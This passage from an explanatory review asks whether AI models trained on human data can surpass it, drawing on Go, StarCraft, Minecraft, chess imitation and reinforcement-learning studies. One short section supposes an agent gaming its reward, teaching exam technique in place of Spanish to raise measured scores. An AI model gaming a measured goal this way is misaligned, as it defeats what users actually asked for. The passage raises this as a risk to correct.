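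The errors suggest that the models were following familiar patterns. In one test, they had seen the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They got every final answer right but every written chain of reasoning wrong. The order does not affect the result, so a model could repeat the familiar order and still reach the correct string.

These failures were easy to repair. The models quickly learned the unseen kind of example once it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. The bound view would lead one to expect this, because the new examples widened the training distribution. It also means that the bound can be easy to move when someone can supply the missing examples.

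The setting is very narrow. Seeing three combinations of two operations gives a model little basis for learning that operations can be combined freely, whereas a large language model has seen many skills combined in many ways. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the task, but they acknowledge that the artificial setting may not capture the richness of natural language. The experiments used imitation training, so they do not test whether RL would have helped.

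Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem that a model's expected error on new problems is at most its training error, plus a term that grows with the difference between the training problems and the new ones, plus a small correction for sample size. This sets an upper limit on the error but does not show that the error must be large when the problems differ, so it is compatible with a model that generalises perfectly.

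Ni and colleagues ran a similar study that did include RL. They first noticed that the same RL method helped different models in different subjects. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 31.2% on a mathematics benchmark but by only 5.2% on a pharmacology one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the increases were 1.4% in mathematics and 16.7% in pharmacology. They suspected that pretraining explained the difference, but they could not check the models' pretraining data.

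They therefore pretrained small models on 67 million artificial examples they had generated, then used 2,000 examples for SFT and another 1,000 for RL. In one test, the familiar problems took one or two steps and the unfamiliar ones took three. In others, the unfamiliar problems had longer inputs, new symbols or new combinations of known operations. RL improved results on the unfamiliar problems only when they overlapped substantially with what the model had already learned. Including more of them in pretraining increased the improvement, until the model was doing so well that there was little left to improve.

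Transfer between problems is the most promising way around the reward-weighting formula. The formula treats each problem separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose practice on short problems raises a model's success rate per step from 50% to 90%. Its chance of completing a 20-step problem then rises from about one in a million to about 12%, even though it has never sampled a full solution to one. This may be roughly how expert iteration reached Polu and colleagues' hardest inequalities.

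Ni and colleagues' results suggest that such transfer itself depends on pretraining. But their models had only four layers and were trained with RL only briefly, so the results are weak evidence about how far a large model could get by training on a long series of gradually harder problems.

### How strongly supporters hold the view

Most of these researchers make claims about current methods. Wu and colleagues describe the limits of current methods for RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they have become more cautious, changing their paper's subtitle from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin". They think better exploration could help models find new solutions, and the earlier version also suggested deliberately giving some probability to neglected kinds of solution. New demonstrations are one way to do that, so this form of the view gives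 developers a reason to keep collecting them.

Ni and colleagues state more firmly that RL of this kind cannot discover completely novel solutions, but they present the finding as a reason to develop algorithms that can.

Zhao and colleagues make the broadest claim, that how well step-by-step reasoning works depends on the gap between training data and test problems rather than on the model's architecture or scale. If that were true in general, a larger language model would also reason poorly on problems unlike its training data, and only different data would help. Their evidence about scale comes from models of up to 14 billion parameters tested on one family of string puzzles, which is too little to support such a general conclusion.

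Foster and colleagues prove one of the strongest results supporting the view that models stay bounded by their training distribution, but they don't hold that view. They describe human training data as a constraint on current models, and think a model could eventually discover abilities beyond those of people if it kept generating proposals and refining them with reliable feedback. Their theorem concerns how much computation this would take when the base model starts far from the solution.

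## The view that human data should be left out from the start

David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, agree that human data limits the systems trained on it. They conclude that a system should learn mainly from its own experience, meaning what happens when it acts. In its strict form, their view excludes human examples even at the start.

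### The case against human data

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton give several reasons why imitation should stop improving models. Developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that is good enough to improve a strong model. Existing human data can't contain new theorems or inventions. Models also pick up people's mistakes. They write that a model trained on human reasoning from a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms.

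Silver and Sutton see human judgement as another limit. If an expert rates a model's suggestion before anyone has tried it, the model can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action leads to. People can still supply these, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it was tasty instead of judging the recipe on paper.

These reasons suggest that imitation alone isn't enough, and people who hold the starting-point view agree. The essay doesn't call for leaving out human data entirely. Its main example, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, started with about a hundred thousand human proofs.

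Silver has since taken a stricter position. In a 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. He imagined releasing a language model in a world where everyone believed the earth was flat. He said the model would go on treating the earth as flat unless it could interact with the world, even if it kept improving its own code.

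The thought experiment shows that a model needs some contact with the world to correct what people taught it, but not that the model would do better without the teaching. The people who worked out that the earth is round had learned from other people first.

Sutton objects partly to what imitation teaches. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model has no goal in the world, so its training gives it no way to determine whether what it says is right. He therefore doubted that imitation gives later learning a useful start. He was more accommodating in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an August 2026 podcast from Sequoia Capital, where he said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that a system could begin with some and keep learning. He complained that, in practice, people attached to human knowledge have tended to neglect learning.

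Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, said on the same podcast that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked. He objects to freezing a language model's weights once people start using it. He would therefore accept a model that began with human text and then kept learning, which the strict version of the view rules out.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

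Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that has adopted the strict version of this view. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe its plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." They work for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the company's first funding round, so they have a stake in its success.

*Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. The company has arranged to use Google Cloud's computers, and in September it confirmed that it had hired six people as cofounders. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II and depended heavily on human data.

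Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026. They eventually want to build a trillion-parameter agent that runs on only 20 watts and does its learning and planning while it acts, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. Sutton thinks this will take fundamentally new methods because he considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient".

Neither company appears to have published research results by early October 2026. The evidence for leaving out human data therefore comes from earlier work, much of it Silver's own research on games.

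### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround the most territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's training began with about 30 million positions from the games of strong human players. A neural network learned to predict the human move and got it right 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning improved it until it won more than 80% of games against the version that only imitated people. Another network learned from self-play to estimate which side would win.

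During a game, AlphaGo used these networks to guide a search through possible continuations. The search worked better when the imitation-only network suggested the moves, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, four games to one in March 2016.

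Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) then left out the human games, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and the rules of the game. For each position, its network gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the final result. A search of 1,600 simulated continuations uses these to work out better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the result z is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training minimises

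(z − v)² − sum over moves of π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes the network better at predicting the winner, and the second makes it imitate the search. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learns by imitation, but the examples come from its own search, as in the expert iteration that Anthony and colleagues used for Hex.

Self-play also solves the problem of getting started. Two players who choose moves at random both play badly, but one of them still wins, so the program has successes and failures to compare from its first game. As it improves, its opponent improves too, so it still wins about half its games. A language model working on competition mathematics has no opponent, so it can't get early successes this way.

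AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

That comparison shows that self-play beat imitation, but not whether a program that starts with imitation and continues with self-play would also lose. AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing this, because it used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89 games to 11.

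The researchers rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

| Program | Started from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

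Huang and Lin credit the rise in rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000 to removing human pretraining and learning only through self-play. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. These gains may not add up exactly, but they could account for most of the difference.

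The 327-point gap between Master and Zero is a better guide to how much strength Master lost by training on human games. Even this may be too high, because Master also used hand-designed board features and AlphaGo Zero did not. The results clearly show that Go programs don't need human games, but they are weaker evidence that human games do lasting harm, since Master had already beaten top professionals in 60 online games without a loss.

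In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) applied nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Their program, AlphaZero, used a separate network for each game, trained without human games. It trained on chess for nine hours, which was enough partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips were generating games in parallel. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6. In Go, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

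### StarCraft and the exploration problem

StarCraft II is much harder to learn by self-play. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and directs an army in real time, while seeing only part of the map. AlphaStar, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

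AlphaStar first learned by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and the researchers kept using human data during reinforcement learning. They penalised the program for moving too far from its imitation of people and rewarded it for following build orders (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) taken from human games. In a smaller test of how much each part of the method mattered, the version with all these uses of human data was rated about 1,540 Elo, compared with about 150 for the version with none.

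A StarCraft player has around 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. Self-play produces a winner every time, but it can only compare strategies the program tries. Suppose a strong strategy requires saving resources for several minutes to build an advanced army. A program that gets halfway through this plan will probably lose to one that attacks early with simple soldiers, so training discourages the plan's first steps, even though the completed plan would have worked. Human games show the program the whole plan. When DeepMind announced the results, it wrote that there was almost no chance of developing successful strategies in such a complex game without prior knowledge.

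The test doesn't prove that human data is indispensable. It covered one map and one pairing of StarCraft's playable races, and each version trained for only 10 billion steps. A better exploration method or much more training might have narrowed the gap.

Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time, also provides a counterexample. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five by self-play without human games, and it beat the world champions. But human knowledge of the game still shaped the training. The researchers rewarded the system for intermediate achievements, such as gaining gold and killing enemies, and scripted some decisions, including which items to buy.

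Silver and Sutton list Go and StarCraft II among the games in which reinforcement learning matched or exceeded people through self-play. They don't mention that the Go and StarCraft programs they cite, AlphaGo and AlphaStar, were first trained on human games.

### Two routes to a diamond

Minecraft has no opponent to provide an even match, so an agent that starts from nothing may have no successes to learn from. To get a diamond, a player has to chop wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better pickaxe, use that to mine iron, smelt the iron in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe, and find and mine one.

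An untrained agent rewarded only at the end would almost never succeed by chance, as with the 20-step solutions described earlier, but one rewarded for each stage can learn the stages one at a time. The two best-known projects both used intermediate rewards, but only one started from human play.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI started from human play in Minecraft. Online Minecraft videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid contractors to play and recorded about 2,000 hours of their games together with key presses and mouse movements. They trained a model on these recordings to infer the controls from the images, then used it to label 70,000 hours of web video. A second model learned to play by imitating the labelled videos.

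The researchers trained the agent further to imitate videos of the early part of the game, then applied reinforcement learning. The agent found diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. When they ran the same reinforcement learning on a network with random weights, it earned almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) used no data from human play in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a world model that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action. The agent practises on short sequences generated by the model and uses its experience in the real game to correct the model. Every agent they trained on the diamond task found at least one diamond, but even late in training, the agents found diamonds in well under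 1% of games.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play | About 2,000 hours recorded with controls, plus 70,000 hours of web video | None |
| Practice in the game | 16.8 billion frames, about 27 years of play | 100 million steps, about 58 days of play |
| Hardware | 720 GPUs for 9 days of imitation, then 80 GPUs and about 57,000 CPUs for 6 days of reinforcement learning | One GPU per agent |
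| Rewards | Items on the way to a diamond pickaxe | 12 items, ending with a diamond |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard, including dragging items to craft them | A short list of actions, with crafting in one step |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | Almost 20% | Well under 1% |

VPT had to work the crafting menus by moving a mouse, as a person does, while DreamerV3 could craft an item by choosing one action. The DreamerV3 researchers also made blocks break faster, because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds down a button long enough to break one. These differences removed some of the exploration problem that human videos had solved for VPT. But VPT also had about 170 times as much practice in the game, so its higher success rate isn't due to the videos alone.

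DreamerV3 shows that an agent can find diamonds in Minecraft without watching people, given simpler controls and rewards along the way. It is unclear how well it would do with a mouse and keyboard. VPT's own learning method could hardly begin when it started from random weights instead of a model trained on human play. In both projects, people guided the agent toward the diamond by choosing which items to reward.

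### From games to the open world

Go suits self-play unusually well. Its rules never change, a computer can simulate it exactly with little computation, and every game has a clear winner. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not move from simulated problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems. They think that agents able to use computers and act in the world can now do so with newer reinforcement learning methods.

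Outside games, the rules change and nobody knows all of them. Sutton and Javed treat this as a reason for their approach. According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation. The agent therefore has to keep learning about whatever part of the world it is in. This is a good argument against freezing a model after training, but a model that started from human text could also keep learning.

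Fast simulation is harder to replace. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A robot that took five minutes to attempt a task would need about 47 years to make that many attempts. A company could use many robots, but it would have to build and maintain them. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time and suggest that this could slow AI's self-improvement.

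Sutton and Javed see problems with the obvious remedy of building simulators or generating synthetic data. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that synthetic data was "a big mistake", because a program written to generate it can capture only a tiny part of the world. It can't reproduce the wear in a particular robot's motors, for example, or what other people are thinking. Javed added that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth generating. If someone wanted a drone that navigates by echolocation, he said, experts would have to work out how it should fly before they could produce the right data.

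Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that some newer self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators when the cars behaved differently on real roads. He and Sutton want the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience, much as DreamerV3 does with its world model.

This objection also counts against some of the other evidence for the view. AlphaZero learned entirely inside a simulator that people wrote, which worked because a program can reproduce the rules of chess perfectly. Huang and Lin say that Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". If people build that world, they will have to decide what it contains, and Javed's complaint about synthetic data would apply there too.

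Silver and Sutton propose basing a clear score on the many things that can be measured in the world, such as profits, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. A neural network would combine these measurements into a reward that fits the user's request. A request to get fitter might produce a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user could then say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward.

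This adjustment matters because a measurement can improve without the user getting what they wanted. An agent rewarded for a student's exam results might teach exam technique and very little Spanish. Silver and Sutton compare correcting the reward to how people change the goals they set for one another when someone games those goals. They admit that correcting the reward can't guarantee the right result. People would also stay involved, since they would have to state their goals and notice when the agent was pursuing the wrong thing.

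The proposal also depends on the agent understanding the request. Current models learn English from human text, which an agent trained strictly from scratch would not have. Huang and Lin write that such an agent could rediscover language, but inventing a language wouldn't enable it to interpret an English speaker's request to "improve my fitness". Silver and Sutton note that experience can include people, as it does for a dog, so an agent could in principle learn English by talking to them. It would need a great many conversations, but people can't talk as fast as a computer can simulate games of Go. A language model could replace the people, but it would itself have learned from human text.

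## Can imitation surpass the people imitated?

Researchers have trained imitators that outperform everyone who supplied their training data. Yet much of the debate assumes that an imitator can at best equal its examples. DeepSeek's developers assumed this when they wrote that human examples cap a model's performance. Research on imitation learning suggests that an imitator may do even worse than its examples, because its small errors can build up over a long task.

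### How small errors build up

An imitator learns what an expert did in the situations the expert got into. When it acts on its own, its mistakes lead it into situations the expert avoided, where it has no examples to follow. Recordings of a good driver, for instance, contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge of the road.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Then

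imitator's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

On a task of T steps, the chance of a first mistake at each step averages at most ε. After that mistake, the imitator may do everything wrong for up to T steps, so the number of extra wrong steps is at most T × ε × T on average. With an error rate of 0.01%, this limit is 1 on a task of 100 steps and 100 on a task of 1,000 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the limits would be 0.01 and 0.1.

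Errors can grow this fast. Suppose a program has to write alternating 0s and 1s by looking at the last digit it wrote, and 1% of the time it repeats that digit instead of switching. After one mistake, every digit is wrong until a second mistake puts the program back in step. A formula quoted in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an average of about 29 wrong digits in the first 100.

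Their remedy, called DAgger, is to have the expert correct the learner on the learner's own attempts. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then tries the task. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the examples so far. The extra cost is then at most about

u × T × ε

where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 5, the 0.01% error rate would cost at most about 0.5 over 1,000 steps. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the method gains nothing.

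Ross and colleagues tested imitation learning on a racing game in which a person steered a kart around a track floating in space. Programs trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of corrections to its own driving, a program no longer fell off the track at all. In a version of Super Mario Bros., programs trained only on an expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, itself a planning program, always jumped well in advance, so its demonstrations never included getting free.

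A more recent robotics paper, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), separates the effect of the corrections from the effect of having more examples. A learner trained on 26,373 labels from a teacher's own runs succeeded 66.7% of the time. With the same number of labels on situations the learner had reached, it succeeded 87.8% of the time. With more than four times as many labels from the teacher's runs, it succeeded only 78.8% of the time.

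The quadratic bound does not apply to all imitation. It measures error by whether the imitator picks the expert's action, whereas language models train on the log-probability of each token. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that with this objective, the number of demonstrations a learner needs can grow in proportion to the task's length instead of its square. If the total reward stays within a fixed range, the number need not grow at all. The result assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly, that the model uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks.

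Language models are unlikely to meet the first of these assumptions, since a model of limited size can't exactly represent all the text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then build up again. Next-token prediction may choose a model that is further from the source than the best available one, by a factor that grows with the length of the text. They prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can fully avoid this. A known statistical method could, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

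Compounding errors therefore remain a concern for long tasks. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the quadratic argument to web-browsing agents that learn from another model's recorded sessions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related work, recommends looking for causes such as poor coverage of the situations a robot meets, rather than blaming imitation itself. It notes that learning from human demonstrations has also solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not.

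The bounds in these results limit how much worse an imitator can be than the expert, but they don't settle whether it can be better.

### Averaging out mistakes

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case in which a model can't outscore the best expert it imitates. Several experts are equally likely to answer any given question, and the model learns to reproduce the mix of their answers perfectly. Its average score is then exactly the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

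A model that imitates experts is limited to their average performance only if it gives each answer as often as they did. Developers can change these frequencies with the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each answer with the probability it has learned. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always picks the most likely answer. If 40% of chess players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly between three bad ones, a model that imitates them perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and almost always near 0.

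Sampling at a low temperature amounts to a vote among the people in the training data. Suppose three independent experts are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the experts instead always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

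| Three experts | Best individual | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independent errors | 70% | 78.4% |
| Each right 70% of the time, identical errors | 70% | 70% |
| One right 95% and two right 70%, independent errors | 95% | 88.9% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent errors | 40% | 35.2% |

Voting can also make answers worse, as the last two rows show. Weaker experts can outvote a much better one, and when most people are wrong about something, voting makes the wrong answer more common. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found a similar limit when AI models deliberated as a group. Google's Gemini forecast more accurately alone than the group did.

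### Chess models that outplayed their examples

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of voting by training models with 50 million parameters on written records of games from Lichess, a chess website. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and another up to 1,500. The models learned to predict the next character of a record. They were given no board, rules or player ratings, and no reward for winning. The researchers then rated each model based on 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

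At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500, though the researchers elsewhere put the first at about 1,450. A 450-point lead over a player at the cap gives an expected score of about 93%. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its cap. The model with a cap of 1,500 didn't exceed it at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Against the easiest Stockfish setting tested, lowering the temperature raised the 1,000-cap model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, because weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

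Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1,500 model failed because its examples were too alike. Random mistakes may be all that separates a player rated 1,000 from one rated 1,500, but they don't fully explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. Players' choices in common positions did vary less in the datasets with higher caps. But the researchers compared only three datasets, which also differed in the players' skill, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

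Voting can also work with a single expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an expert usually plays the best move and sometimes picks one at random, an imitator at low temperature can outplay that expert. With one expert or many, the better move was already common in the data. The researchers say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Combining different people's knowledge

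People write more about what they know, but the proof of a ceiling assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If each also writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that perfectly imitates the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time on both subjects, even at temperature 1. If the two experts wrote equally often about both subjects, the model would score 50%.

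In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "skill selection" and test it with simulated experts writing about a fictional world. They replaced the names in a real database of facts with invented ones, so that a model couldn't know the facts from pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the experts' writing. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

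The same fictional world gives an example of voting. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent random errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%.

Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, but neither could say where the company's founder was born. This time, the researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples in which a single expert combined two facts. They then tested whether the model could combine facts from different experts.

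The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a baseline that guessed from simple associations between names and relations. Varying the wording of the separate facts raised this to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Writing out the step splits one question that nobody could answer into two that somebody could, so this is another case of skill selection.

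These results show more success at recombination than those of Zhao and colleagues, whose small models almost never managed a new pairing of two familiar string operations. One likely reason is that Zhao's models were trained on only three pairings, while Abreu's model was trained on tens of thousands of combined facts, and its accuracy rose steadily as that number grew. Still, Abreu's model failed on most of the new combinations when it answered directly, even though it had learned nearly all the separate facts.

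### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters trained in this way. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the study found that the imitators were still well below ChatGPT.

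Tests of knowledge gave different results. The researchers used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, to compare a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations with about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers of the same type as those in the test.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 17% | 20% |
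| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. The broad training taught the models ChatGPT's style but made them worse at recalling facts. They used lists where ChatGPT did and sounded just as authoritative, which probably misled the crowdworkers. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation, and that ChatGPT's own ability roughly limited how well its imitators could perform.

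This is consistent with the chess results. The chess models learned from a huge number of games by many different players, so they could average out individual mistakes. The models trained to imitate ChatGPT had one source, and their imitation data, about a thousandth the size of their pretraining data, was too small to supply the knowledge their base models lacked.

The study is also a poor guide to distillation today, because Olmo 3, which had a much stronger base model and far more examples, reached most of its final AIME score by imitating other models. Even in 2023, the narrower training closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the 13-billion-parameter base model and ChatGPT.

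### How far above its sources imitation has gone

A model can surpass the people it imitates. One chess model reached a rating about 450 points above the best player in its training data, and another model, trained on experts who knew 20% of the facts, reached over 80% accuracy. Yet none of the three chess models played much above 1,500, and Stockfish's easiest setting in the test was still a slight favourite against the model trained on players rated up to 1,000. In the second model's fictional world, every correct answer was either in the data or a combination of two facts that were. Abreu and colleagues say their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

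Reinforcement learning could go further than imitation because it doesn't depend on how common a solution is. If 1 in 1,000 writers solves a problem correctly and the rest make the same mistake, a model that imitates them will make that mistake almost every time at a low temperature. A verifier would reward the rare solution whenever the model produced it, and training could make it the usual answer. AlphaGo Zero's self-play, for example, soon overtook imitation of human moves.

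Some gains from reinforcement learning may be the same as those from voting, which means sampling a model many times and taking its most common answer. If a model is right on 40% of its attempts at a problem and its wrong answers are scattered, either method could make it right nearly every time. A higher score on single attempts therefore doesn't show that the model can solve anything new.

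## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacked?

Researchers usually test whether RL adds abilities by comparing a model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts, before and after RL. If RL has only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, pass@1 rises, but pass@k over hundreds of attempts stays about the same or falls. A model that has gained new abilities also solves problems that it failed before RL with the same large number of attempts. Experiments have produced both results, and much of the difference seems to depend on how close the model was to solving the problems before RL began.

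### Giving the base model more attempts

Much of the debate responds to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team compared five base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by RL on mathematics, including the DAPO model. The mathematics tests ranged from the school word problems in GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most of these benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME. The team also tested RL-trained models for programming and for mathematics with images.

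The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the AIME, one RL-trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points on single attempts but fell behind with more attempts.

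The base and RL-trained models also solved mostly the same problems. A base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. After RL, it solved 19, all among the original 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, RL led to one newly solved problem and four that were no longer solved.

To see how this develops during training, Yue and colleagues trained the same base model themselves on 2,000 competition problems.

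| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by about 15 points on new problems and hardly changed pass@256. The next 300 steps added another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points. In those later steps, the model was largely getting better at the 2,000 problems it kept seeing. The decline in pass@256 may therefore be due more to repeating a small problem set than to long RL training in general.

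The early effect of RL was also close to neutral. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, pass@256 on new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six finished slightly above the base model. These runs are good evidence that RL didn't expand the set of problems the model could solve, but weaker evidence that RL must shrink that set.

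RL makes a model's answers less varied, which alone could explain why extra attempts help it less than they help the base model. The team tested this by raising the sampling temperature of an RL-trained model until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Lucky answers

A model that makes a thousand attempts at a problem may get the answer right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 64% of the time. Models' guesses aren't spread so evenly, but a base model that gives many different wrong answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance than an RL-trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Guessing could therefore produce the crossing curves even if the base model were worse at working out the answers.

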